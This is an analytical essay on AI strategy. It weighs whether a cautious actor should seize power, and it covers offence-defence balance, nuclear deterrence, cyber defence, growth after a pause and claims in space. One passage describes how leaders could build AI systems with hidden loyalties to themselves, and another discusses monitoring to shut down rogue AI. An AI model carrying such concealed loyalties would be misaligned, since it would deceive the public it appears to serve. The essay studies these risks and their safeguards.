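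Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree that humans could lose control of AI but expect to avoid it, and Aschenbrenner considers a close race the most dangerous kind. One commenter on Tegmark's essay said the main disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose, for example, that without a race there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and, if that does not happen, a 30% chance of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of avoiding both is 63%. If racing cuts the chance of dictatorship to 10%, it improves the overall odds only when the chance of losing control stays below 30%.

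Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and ban AGI until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of jet engines must. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. Aschenbrenner thinks that governments alarmed enough to accept such limits would also understand what they could gain by breaking them. That objection is strongest if the first country to build AGI can control it. If both governments believed that neither could control AGI, breaking the limits would gain them nothing.

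### Whether the winner would give power back

The case for seizing power to keep options open depends on what the winner does next. Those who lose control cannot undo the seizure, and they have only the winner's promise that it will be temporary.

Rulers have sometimes returned emergency powers. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for terms of up to six months, and they normally stepped down. They had good reason to, because other officials remained in office and the soldiers were citizens who could refuse to follow them. In the first century BC, after armies had become loyal to their commanders, Sulla took the dictatorship with no time limit. He resigned, but Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

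AI could remove the same checks more thoroughly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could replace those people. They describe how leaders could build AI systems loyal to themselves, hide loyalties in systems that appear to serve the public, or keep the most powerful AI abilities for themselves. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems.

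A cautious group that planned to seize power would need to avoid these safeguards, because they work against anyone who tries to take over. Weakening them would also help less scrupulous groups. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that preventing AI-enabled coups may be very important because fanatical and malevolent people are especially prone to grab power.

A defender could answer that a group that doubts its own values has more reason than most to step down, but once in control it would still have rivals, and it could always decide that the danger had not passed. Aschenbrenner admits it would be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power, and hopes that America's constitutional tradition will be enough.

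### Whether the others would be worse

To justify seizing power, a cautious actor must be confident that its rivals would do worse. That confidence is similar to the kind it claims not to have, but not quite the same. People can doubt their own answers and still be sure that jailing everyone who disagrees is a bad way to find better ones. Aschenbrenner's defence of democracy relies on this distinction.

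The argument supports opposing regimes that suppress dissent, but not everyone with firm beliefs. If a rival's creed is as likely to be right as the cautious actor's own best guess, the cautious actor would gain very little by attacking unless it could expect to reflect well after winning. It also has to compare the rival with what it would itself become after seizing power, not with what it is now. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objects that he is giving this power to an American government that has just invaded another country. Amodei partly concedes the point by ranking democracies as the second-greatest threat. But he could reply that elections and courts can still remove a bad American government, as long as AI does not make them powerless.

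### Between passivity and seizure

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course substantially, but thinks many institutions should make the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that could disable any computers running rogue AI. A single company that imposed this system on the world would carry out a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or approved a part, no single one of them would have to change the whole world at once.

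Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused, and he asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would do it. He is right that sharing the work does not reduce the total power of the system. But it does mean several institutions would have to conspire to abuse it, which is a real advantage over a system with one owner.

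Critch also thinks humanity should develop tools to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers are not the ones planning to build them. A group of states could hold these tools and require most members to approve their use, which would reduce the risk from the unilateralist's curse. The rule would need an exception for emergencies that leave no time to vote, and a member that wanted to act alone would be tempted to declare such an emergency.

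A country that already leads can also limit itself before it wins. Amodei suggests that a court or legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that governments should ban their use at home. Such limits would put a democracy at little disadvantage against foreign rivals. They would also make its promises easier to believe if outsiders could check that the switch worked.

### What would have to be true

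The value of seizing power depends on whether the attempt succeeds and on what the winner does afterwards. Let s be the chance of success and h the chance that the winner then keeps choices open and reflects well. In the earlier example, good reflection leads to a future worth 0.9, and acting on present beliefs leads to one worth 0.5. If a failed attempt is worth 0, seizing power is worth s × (0.9h + 0.5(1 − h)). If a rival's future is also worth 0, waiting is worth 0.9(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rival wins in the meantime.

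| Chance that the seizure succeeds | Chance that the winner keeps choices open | Risk from waiting above which seizure is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | any risk at all |
| 80% | 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 61% |

If success were certain but the winner never reflected, the threshold would be the 44% given earlier. The table favors seizure by assuming that a winner who stops reflecting still acts on its original best guess. If power corrupted the winner so badly that its future had no value, the threshold in the third row would rise from 38% to 60%. The table also leaves out the harm a failed attempt does by provoking others, and the possibility that an agreement would reduce the risk from waiting.

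The argument can therefore succeed, but only for an actor that has good evidence on several points at once. It would need to know that its advantage was decisive, whereas the Americans found in 1949 that theirs was not. It would also need to know that its rivals were likely to win, would be much worse, and would not respond by attacking first. And it would need lasting political support. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing have held up better than those about politics. He expected governments to tighten security, but they loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals.

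Before a group seizes power, outsiders can look for evidence of whether it would give that power back. A group that means to return power can accept inspection now, share control of its strongest systems and let others hold the means to stop it. If it refuses these limits while rivals can still punish it, there is little reason to expect it to accept them once it has no such rivals.

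## Whether restrained actors can defend what they hold

A cautious actor that has neither bound nor beaten its rivals may still be safe if it is too hard to attack. It could then fall behind in wealth and still decide its own future. If attack is easy, it must keep up with its strongest rivals or risk losing everything. People who expect defence to be easy therefore see less need for a world government or a first strike, while those who expect the opposite think waiting is reckless.

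Assadi suggests that a strong defensive advantage may once have protected the foragers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. They kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. That protection weakened once other people built better ships. The Sentinelese, who live on one of the islands, now rely partly on an Indian law that forbids outsiders to land.

### The share a defender needs

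The *offence-defence balance* compares what an attacker must spend to take something with what its owner must spend to keep it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to attack first. He counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann leave it out in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

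Suppose attackers need k times a defender's resources to win. Suppose also that the defender holds a share s of the world's resources, everyone else attacks it together, and both sides spend the same fraction of what they have. The attackers hold 1 − s, so the defender survives if 1 − s is less than ks, or equivalently if s is greater than 1/(1 + k). The defender therefore needs more than 25% of the world's resources if k is 3, and more than 75% if k is 1/3.

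In practice, a defender rarely faces the whole world. If k is 3 and the largest likely alliance against it holds 30% of all resources, the defender needs only slightly more than 10%. But an attacker may care more about winning. If it commits three times the share of its resources that the defender does, it cancels out a k of 3, and the defender again needs half of all resources to hold out against the whole world.

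If defence takes few resources, a cautious group can also hold out longer against a rival that grows faster. In the earlier example, the cautious group started with 90% of all resources and grew either 1 or 20 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival.

| Attacker's required advantage (k) | Share the defender needs | Years until the group falls below it, with a 1-point gap | The same, with a 20-point gap |
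|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 110 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 220 | 11 |
| 3 | 25% | 330 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 9% | 450 | 22.5 |

Making an attack take ten times the resources only about doubles the time the group has. Better defence therefore delays the danger but does not remove it while the rival keeps growing faster.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The table treats k as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that k can change as both sides invest more, even if the ratio between their investments stays the same. For example, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went around it. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap, and the extra German forces would have been far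 less useful against a complete wall.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. It needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point, and each point has room for at most one unit of troops. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

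Software follows the same pattern. Attackers prize "zero-days", flaws that they have found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. On average, one flaw will be on both lists, so the attacker has nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 on average. But if each finds 90, the average falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

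More investment helps the attacker first and the defender later, provided that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and wins at every point it covers. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time. If ten missiles come, one gets through on average. With a hundred times as many missiles and interceptors, a hundred get through. The ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

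AI could help people find many more flaws or build many more drones, moving both sides along these curves quickly. A cautious actor might be in serious danger for several years and then fairly safe. Even if defence wins in the long run, the actor may not survive until then.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack it couldn't stop if it can ruin the attacker afterwards. This second-strike capability lets small nuclear states resist much larger ones, whatever their share of the world's resources. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call it the central pillar of deterrence and doubt that AI will end it. Lalwani says one way to undermine it would be a "splendid first strike" that destroyed a rival's entire arsenal. The attacker would have to locate every weapon, including those on submarines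 and mobile launchers.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposing view, that a large lead in AI could make such a strike possible, but the requirements it sets out are demanding. The attacker would have to stop its rival from launching on warning, track all of the rival's submarines in real time and destroy them within minutes. Against China or Russia, it would also have to find their mobile launchers.

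Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. Even if the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90%, and a single survivor could launch hundreds of warheads. But this assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', and a new detection method could expose the whole fleet at once.

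*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit, argues that an attack that destroyed most American nuclear forces is extremely difficult to imagine. It describes an attack that killed the president and other leaders as a more serious concern. The United States guards against this with aircraft from which leaders can keep working and procedures that let the president order a strike before enemy warheads land.

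Fast procedures leave less time to notice a false alarm. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously if they think AI has made their weapons easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an enemy could reliably locate its submarines. The state might lose that confidence before its submarines were actually vulnerable.

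Nuclear forces also change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take eleven years to build if finished on schedule in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a rival might find a way to counter these weapons before anyone could replace them.

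Even a secure nuclear arsenal may not protect against the gradual takeover Amodei describes, and most cautious actors, including companies and political movements, have no nuclear weapons.

### Attack and defence in software

Much recent research on AI and computer security expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites such research and argues that AI agents can attack effectively without being expert hackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports research on attackers who hide new flaws in what look like software fixes. These attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences catch only around 62% of them.

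The best evidence on the other side comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, mostly because fewer flaws were already being exploited when the firms disclosed them.

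The fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited is encouraging, but the number exploited did not change. The firms were disclosing far more flaws, so the larger total may explain much of the fall. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because attackers would probably never have found the same ones. In the model of a program with 100 flaws, his argument is nearly right while each side finds only a few, but wrong once the defender finds most of them. Mosk's results show that defenders are finding more flaws, but not how many remain.

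The firms also had better AI than outsiders could get, so the study does not show who wins when both sides have the same model. Nor could Mosk see whether users installed the fixes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that poorly funded organisations running old systems face attackers with AI but cannot use AI defences themselves, and extends the point to whole countries. A cautious actor would therefore need early access to the best models and the staff to act on what those models found, and it would have neither if it avoided advanced AI altogether.

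### Biology, drones and persuasion

In biology the evidence is thinner, but one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Defenders can't protect people from a new virus as quickly as they can patch software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine. AI might shorten the search for a vaccine, but people would still have to test, make and distribute it.

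An attacker that wants to rule the world has limited use for a disease that would also kill its own people. The danger to cautious actors would be much greater if the attacker could protect them in advance, because it could then take its rivals' factories and computers, which a pandemic would leave intact.

Drones have helped both attackers and defenders. In the war in Ukraine, cheap drones have made it very dangerous to move troops and vehicles near the front, which makes territory harder to capture. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at air bases far behind the front. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that as drone swarms grow, attackers will benefit at first. Defenders might eventually fill the air around a target with their own drones, which, unlike interceptor missiles, can hover and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel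 and Dafoe call this outcome plausible but far from certain.

The 1/(1 + k) rule does not work for persuasion, because people who change their minds may hand over their resources without a fight. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. AI can therefore move people towards the truth, but a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Neither experiment gave people an AI adviser to help them check what they were told. Whether such advisers can keep up with the persuaders matters especially to cautious actors, who have to keep listening to other views to reflect.

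### Building technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should try to shift the balance towards defence. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, a programme he calls d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow pandemics, software with mathematical proofs of security, and tools that let the public add corrections to misleading posts. He argues that freedom does better where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped to protect it.

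This suits a cautious actor well because it requires no treaty or conquest, and one funder can start without waiting for anyone else. Clean air also protects against diseases that nobody has yet identified.

One objection is that defensive tools often help attackers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of programs that detect software flaws, since criminals can use those flaws to break in. Project Glasswing reduced this problem by giving defenders a head start, but only because one company decided who would get the model. That control conflicts with Buterin's hope of decentralising power. The project also left out firms in China and Russia, which cautious people there depend on.

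A programme to strengthen defence could make things worse if it only reduced a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large.

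Defence may also improve too slowly. A superintelligent system might invent attacks that no defender had imagined, and Buterin accepts that d/acc alone may not be enough. In 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, humanity should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time to prepare. That would require worldwide control over chips, which his programme was otherwise meant to make unnecessary.

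### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics of offense-defense theory say that it lacks an agreed definition and that nobody can measure the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann reject both criticisms. Their definition improves on simpler ones that assume a fixed ratio. Under a fixed ratio, an attacker that needs $3 million to beat a defender with $1 million must need $6 million to beat one with $2 million. As Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can vary with the defender's spending. But their definition still treats an attack as either succeeding or failing. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead ask what an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success, so the answer depends on the aim of the attack as well as on both sides' spending.

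No single balance between attack and defence therefore applies everywhere. A country might be almost impossible to invade but easy to cripple through its power grid, and an attacker will choose whichever method achieves its aim most easily. A cautious actor should plan around its weakest important defence, because averaging its defences would hide the danger.

Leaders also misjudge the balance. Before the First World War, European governments failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defence, and they did not expect slaughter on the scale that followed. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is any meaningful balance that substantially affects the likelihood of war. He also describes a dispute over whether states can reveal peaceful intentions by choosing defensive weapons. If they can, an undecided power could reassure its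 neighbours by building only defensive weapons. Sceptics answer that an aggressor has good reason to disguise its plans by doing the same.

Researchers can usefully measure specific things, such as the cost of shooting down a drone, without calculating a single offence-defence balance for the whole world. It is much harder to support a general claim that the future will favour defence.

### War between star systems

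That broader claim matters most in space. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone found a way to overcome them. Once there were no major technologies left to invent, though, an advantage might last indefinitely. If star systems were easy to defend at that point, whoever held them could keep them permanently. A cautious actor could then protect the systems it already held, but this would give it no claim to those it had left for later.

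People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him. An attacker has to send everything it needs across light years, while the defender has a whole star's energy nearby. But a projectile launched from ten light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days after the light from its launch, leaving the defender little time to find and stop it. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies too far apart to reach one another, which is a defence nobody could overcome. This will take tens of billions of years, so it would not help an actor defeated before then.

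### When cheap defence protects tyrants

Cheap defence also protects the regimes that cautious actors would most like to see fall. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is worth only about $30 billion a year. Its government has been able to abuse its people partly because it can inflict enormous damage on any country that intervenes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. If AI ended both ageing and rebellion, invasion might be the only way left to remove such a government, and a strong defensive advantage would rule that out too.

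A cautious actor might still accept the bargain, since it would keep its own future open. But it would have to abandon people trapped under governments that had closed off their futures. Who is protected depends on the kind of defence. Fortified borders protect rulers from outsiders, while private communication and secure personal computers can also protect people from their own rulers.

### What would settle the matter in each domain

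For software, the most useful measurement is how much separate searches for flaws overlap. If two independent teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 80 are the same, the program probably has about 125 in total (100 × 100 ÷ 80), and defenders are close to finding them all. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. Teams that use similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate will be too low unless the teams use models that work differently. Researchers should also count successful break-ins at ordinary organisations, since disclosures by the largest firms are weak evidence of how often these occur.

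Navies could use AI to hunt their own submarines and record how often the submarines evaded tracking. If every submarine regularly escaped for days at a time, a disarming strike would remain risky. But governments would want to keep the results secret, so rivals might still fear that the tracking was reliable.

In biology, the question is whether protection can reach most people faster than a new disease spreads. Emergency drills could measure how quickly people get protection, and trials in schools and offices could show how much cleaner air slows the disease. For drones, armies could repeat a mock attack with ten times as many on each side. If fewer attacking drones then reached the target, larger swarms would favour defence. Tests of persuasion should give some people an AI adviser, have another AI system argue for false claims, and check months later what everyone believes.

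No one can test how a war between stars would go. Physicists could calculate what it would take to detect and stop a projectile travelling close to the speed of light, but the answer would depend on weapons and defences that nobody has invented. An actor that plans to give up ground now because it expects its star system to be safe later would be relying on the least tested claim in the argument.

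## How much ground a delay loses

An actor that gives up ground now in the hope of safety later needs to know how much it is giving up. If caution permanently slows its growth, its share of resources shrinks every year, as with the group in the earlier example that started with 90% of all resources. If it stops once and then grows as fast as everyone else, it falls behind by a fixed proportion.

### What one pause costs

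If two countries of equal size both grow at 3% a year and one pauses for a year, the other ends up 3% larger and is still 3% larger a century later. If both instead double every year, a two-year pause leaves the one that paused with a quarter of its rival's resources. The loss depends on how many doublings the country misses. After a pause of length d, its rival has 2^(d/T) times its resources, where T is the time resources take to double.

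| Time resources take to double | Rival's gain from a one-month pause | Rival's gain from a one-year pause | Pause that uses up a nine-to-one lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 0.2% | 3% | 74 years |
| 1 year | 6% | 2 times | 3.2 years |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4,096 times | 3.2 months |

These figures are for a complete stop. Growing at half speed for two years costs as much as stopping for one.

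A country that falls behind may still be able to defend itself. If attackers need three times a defender's resources, a country that starts out equal to its rival can miss about 1.6 doublings before the rival can overpower it, or 3.3 if attackers need ten times as much. But this assumes both have the same technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If so, missing a single doubling could be enough to let the rival overpower it.

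### How fast AI might make economies grow

Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, from standard data on American industry, that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he says the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

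*The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure for robot factories built with today's physical technology. It predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. A country with a nine-to-one lead in output would lose that lead before the robots arrived if it missed this stage entirely and its rival did not.

Conventional forecasts are far lower. Capital Economics' *Ignore straight line forecasts* estimates that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the decade after widespread adoption. A country that missed that entire boost would end the decade about 14% poorer than it could have been. If output instead doubled every year, a ten-year pause would leave a country's economy about a thousandth the size of a rival's that kept growing. The two forecasts concern different situations, since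 Binder's rate applies only once machines can do all the work.

It is hard to estimate how much ground a country would lose by pausing AI research today, because the loss depends on how fast economies will grow after full automation, which nobody yet knows. While economies grow at 3% a year, a one-year pause may lose the country almost nothing at first. But if the pause delays full automation by a year, and output then doubles annually, a rival that was the same size and didn't pause will be twice as large by the time the country automates.

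### When growth speeds up with size

A country that pauses falls behind by a fixed proportion only if large economies grow no faster than small ones. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could make large economies grow faster. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

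His simplified model gives a country's output after t years as Y₀/(1 − cY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and c is a constant. A country's growth rate is therefore always proportional to its output. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows at 3% a year, so the smaller one grows at 2%. The larger country's share rises from 60% to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. The formula gives it infinite output four months later, so real growth would have to slow down before then, but by that time the smaller country's share would be tiny.

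In this model, the lead a rival gains from a single pause keeps growing after the pause ends. If two equal countries both start out growing at 3% a year and one pauses for the first year, its rival is 3% larger when the pause ends, 30% larger by year 30 and four times as large by year 33.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so a larger trading bloc has an advantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow faster alone, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more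 than half.

No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be painful. The United States would have to learn to build ASML's machines itself, for example. Davidson considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week in 11 days. A government might accept a setback that short in exchange for permanent dominance.

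Davidson is less sure how to answer the objection that followers can copy. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can take it apart or steal the plans. If American companies had the best AI, they would compete to sell its services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Their AI systems might then teach German workers to build robots on German machines, and the robots would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop them from making very profitable sales.

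Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Its members might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal participants can shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure them.

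A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay expects copying to become much harder because AI systems will do all the sensitive work, leaving no human employees to leak secrets or spy. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, and maybe of months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. But a nation with 1% of world output needs more than six doublings to match everyone else, even if their output doesn't grow. At Binder's rate that takes more than six years, so a lead of a few months would be enough only if growth were much faster than he estimates.

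A company would have to grow even more. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would need to double its capital nine times to overtake it. If the monopoly lasted nine months, that would mean doubling every month. Davidson originally thought growth that fast was unlikely immediately after AGI, but later wrote that it seemed more plausible.

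A country can outgrow the others without attacking anyone, so strong borders don't protect against falling behind. Cautious countries that want to keep humanity's options open can also outgrow the rest, if together they produce more than half of world output and trade mostly with one another. A member that pauses will fall behind its own allies, which is less dangerous than falling behind a rival, as long as the other members keep the bloc's share of world output above half.

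### A head start in space

On Earth, growth eventually runs into limits, which gives followers time to catch up. A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. Davidson imagines that better technology has given the United States 90% of world output. If everyone stayed on Earth, other countries would eventually learn the same technology and catch up. But if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their output at that moment, the United States would keep 90% of it even after losing its technological lead. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could seize more than 60% of the resources.

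JordanStone, who writes about space and AI on the EA Forum, thinks a small head start might be enough to take most of them. He is concerned about a "Dyson swarm", a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A company could mine an asteroid, build collectors from the material, and use their power to mine more. By his estimate, it would have about 80 times its original collector area after four years and 150 times after five. If it had initially invested $500 million, a rival that began four years later would have to invest $40 billion to match it immediately. It might be impossible to build and launch that much equipment in time.

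An 80-fold increase in four years is just over six doublings, so the calculation is the same as for a pause. A rival would need the $40 billion only to catch up at once. If it was willing to stay four years behind, it could still start with $500 million and build the same number of collectors four years after the leader, provided there was still room for them. There might not be, because collectors close to the Sun shade those further out, so each builder would have a reason to move closer.

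JordanStone gives only about a 20% chance that someone could hide such a project behind ordinary asteroid mining, and doubts that the disguise would last long. He estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, but calls this a subjective opinion that he has not justified well. He also warns that such a contest would be hard to predict, especially if it follows superintelligence.

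Commenters raised further doubts. One pointed out that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every country with the technology would be racing to grow rather than sitting idle for a year. Another compared today's space companies with a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which could hardly be kept secret.

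Davidson asked whether anything about space itself favoured the first mover. He suspected that Earth had so much room for growth that one country might become dominant before it went to space at all. JordanStone replied that the danger was much the same as in Davidson's essay, but that a first mover might also shut others out of space. He also suggested, without being sure, that it might reach resources first and defend them.

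Shutting others out of space is at least imaginable with present technology. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026), the company has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. In a Forethought podcast (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to about 99%, and whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder". Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Filling orbits with debris would probably be a poor way to keep rivals out. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Fin Moorhouse points out that rockets could carry more shielding with a manageable increase in weight, though he thinks there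 may be better ways to block launches.

### Why strong defence rewards the first claim

The easier resources are to defend, the more an actor loses by leaving them unclaimed. Easy defence protects what a cautious actor already owns, but it also protects whatever others claim while that actor waits. For example, two equally strong powers might both be able to mine the asteroids, but one holds back for ten years while the other occupies them all. The power that waited could still take some of them if attackers needed only a third of the owner's forces, but not if they needed ten times the owner's forces.

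The rule for sharing out star systems could therefore matter permanently. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a first-come rule would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement might also begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. But one hour of that output equals more than 100,000 years of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a group would need a large array of collectors in space before sending so many ships quickly. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could then have a great advantage in claiming everything else.

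In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks countries or companies will probably keep whatever they seize in space, which he calls "seizers keepers". He suggests that new space laws and treaties could make claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause would meet little resistance now, because few officials expect it to matter within 10 to 30 years. Once officials realise that settlement is coming, they may have only a few years to act.

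If no such rule exists, a cautious actor can still claim its own share and leave it unused.

### What waiting costs if nobody is racing

If everyone waits, very little is lost. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the Hubble Space Telescope's famous long-exposure pictures show mainly galaxies that are already beyond it. More galaxies pass out of reach every year, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion.

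At that rate, humanity would lose 0.0002% of what it could otherwise reach during MacAskill's ten-thousand-year reflection, and 0.02% during a million-year one. In the earlier example, reflection raised the expected value of the future from 0.5 to 0.9. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people reach, that improvement would make up for losing up to 44% of them. It would take a delay of more than two billion years to lose that many.

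If everyone waits a year, the loss can therefore be one part in five billion. If one actor waits alone while output doubles annually, its size relative to its rival can halve.

A cautious actor could let rivals leave first and still reach distant galaxies ahead of them, provided that it kept up in technology and nobody stopped it from launching. If two ships travel close to the speed of light and the second leaves a year later but flies 0.01% faster, the second overtakes the first after about 10,000 years. A trip to the nearest large galaxy takes about 2.5 million years, so the second ship arrives more than two centuries earlier. While spacecraft are still improving, an early launch therefore secures mainly nearby stars.

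### Which delays are cheap

A cautious actor that keeps gathering resources can wait to decide what they are for without missing any doublings. It also loses little ground in a long pause if its rivals pause too. If it pauses alone, it loses little while growth is slow, unless the pause makes it late for a period of much faster growth, but it loses a great deal once output doubles every year or faster. Agreements to stay with slow growth may also be hardest to keep then because, as Binder argues in his Forethought interview, competition makes such restraint unstable.

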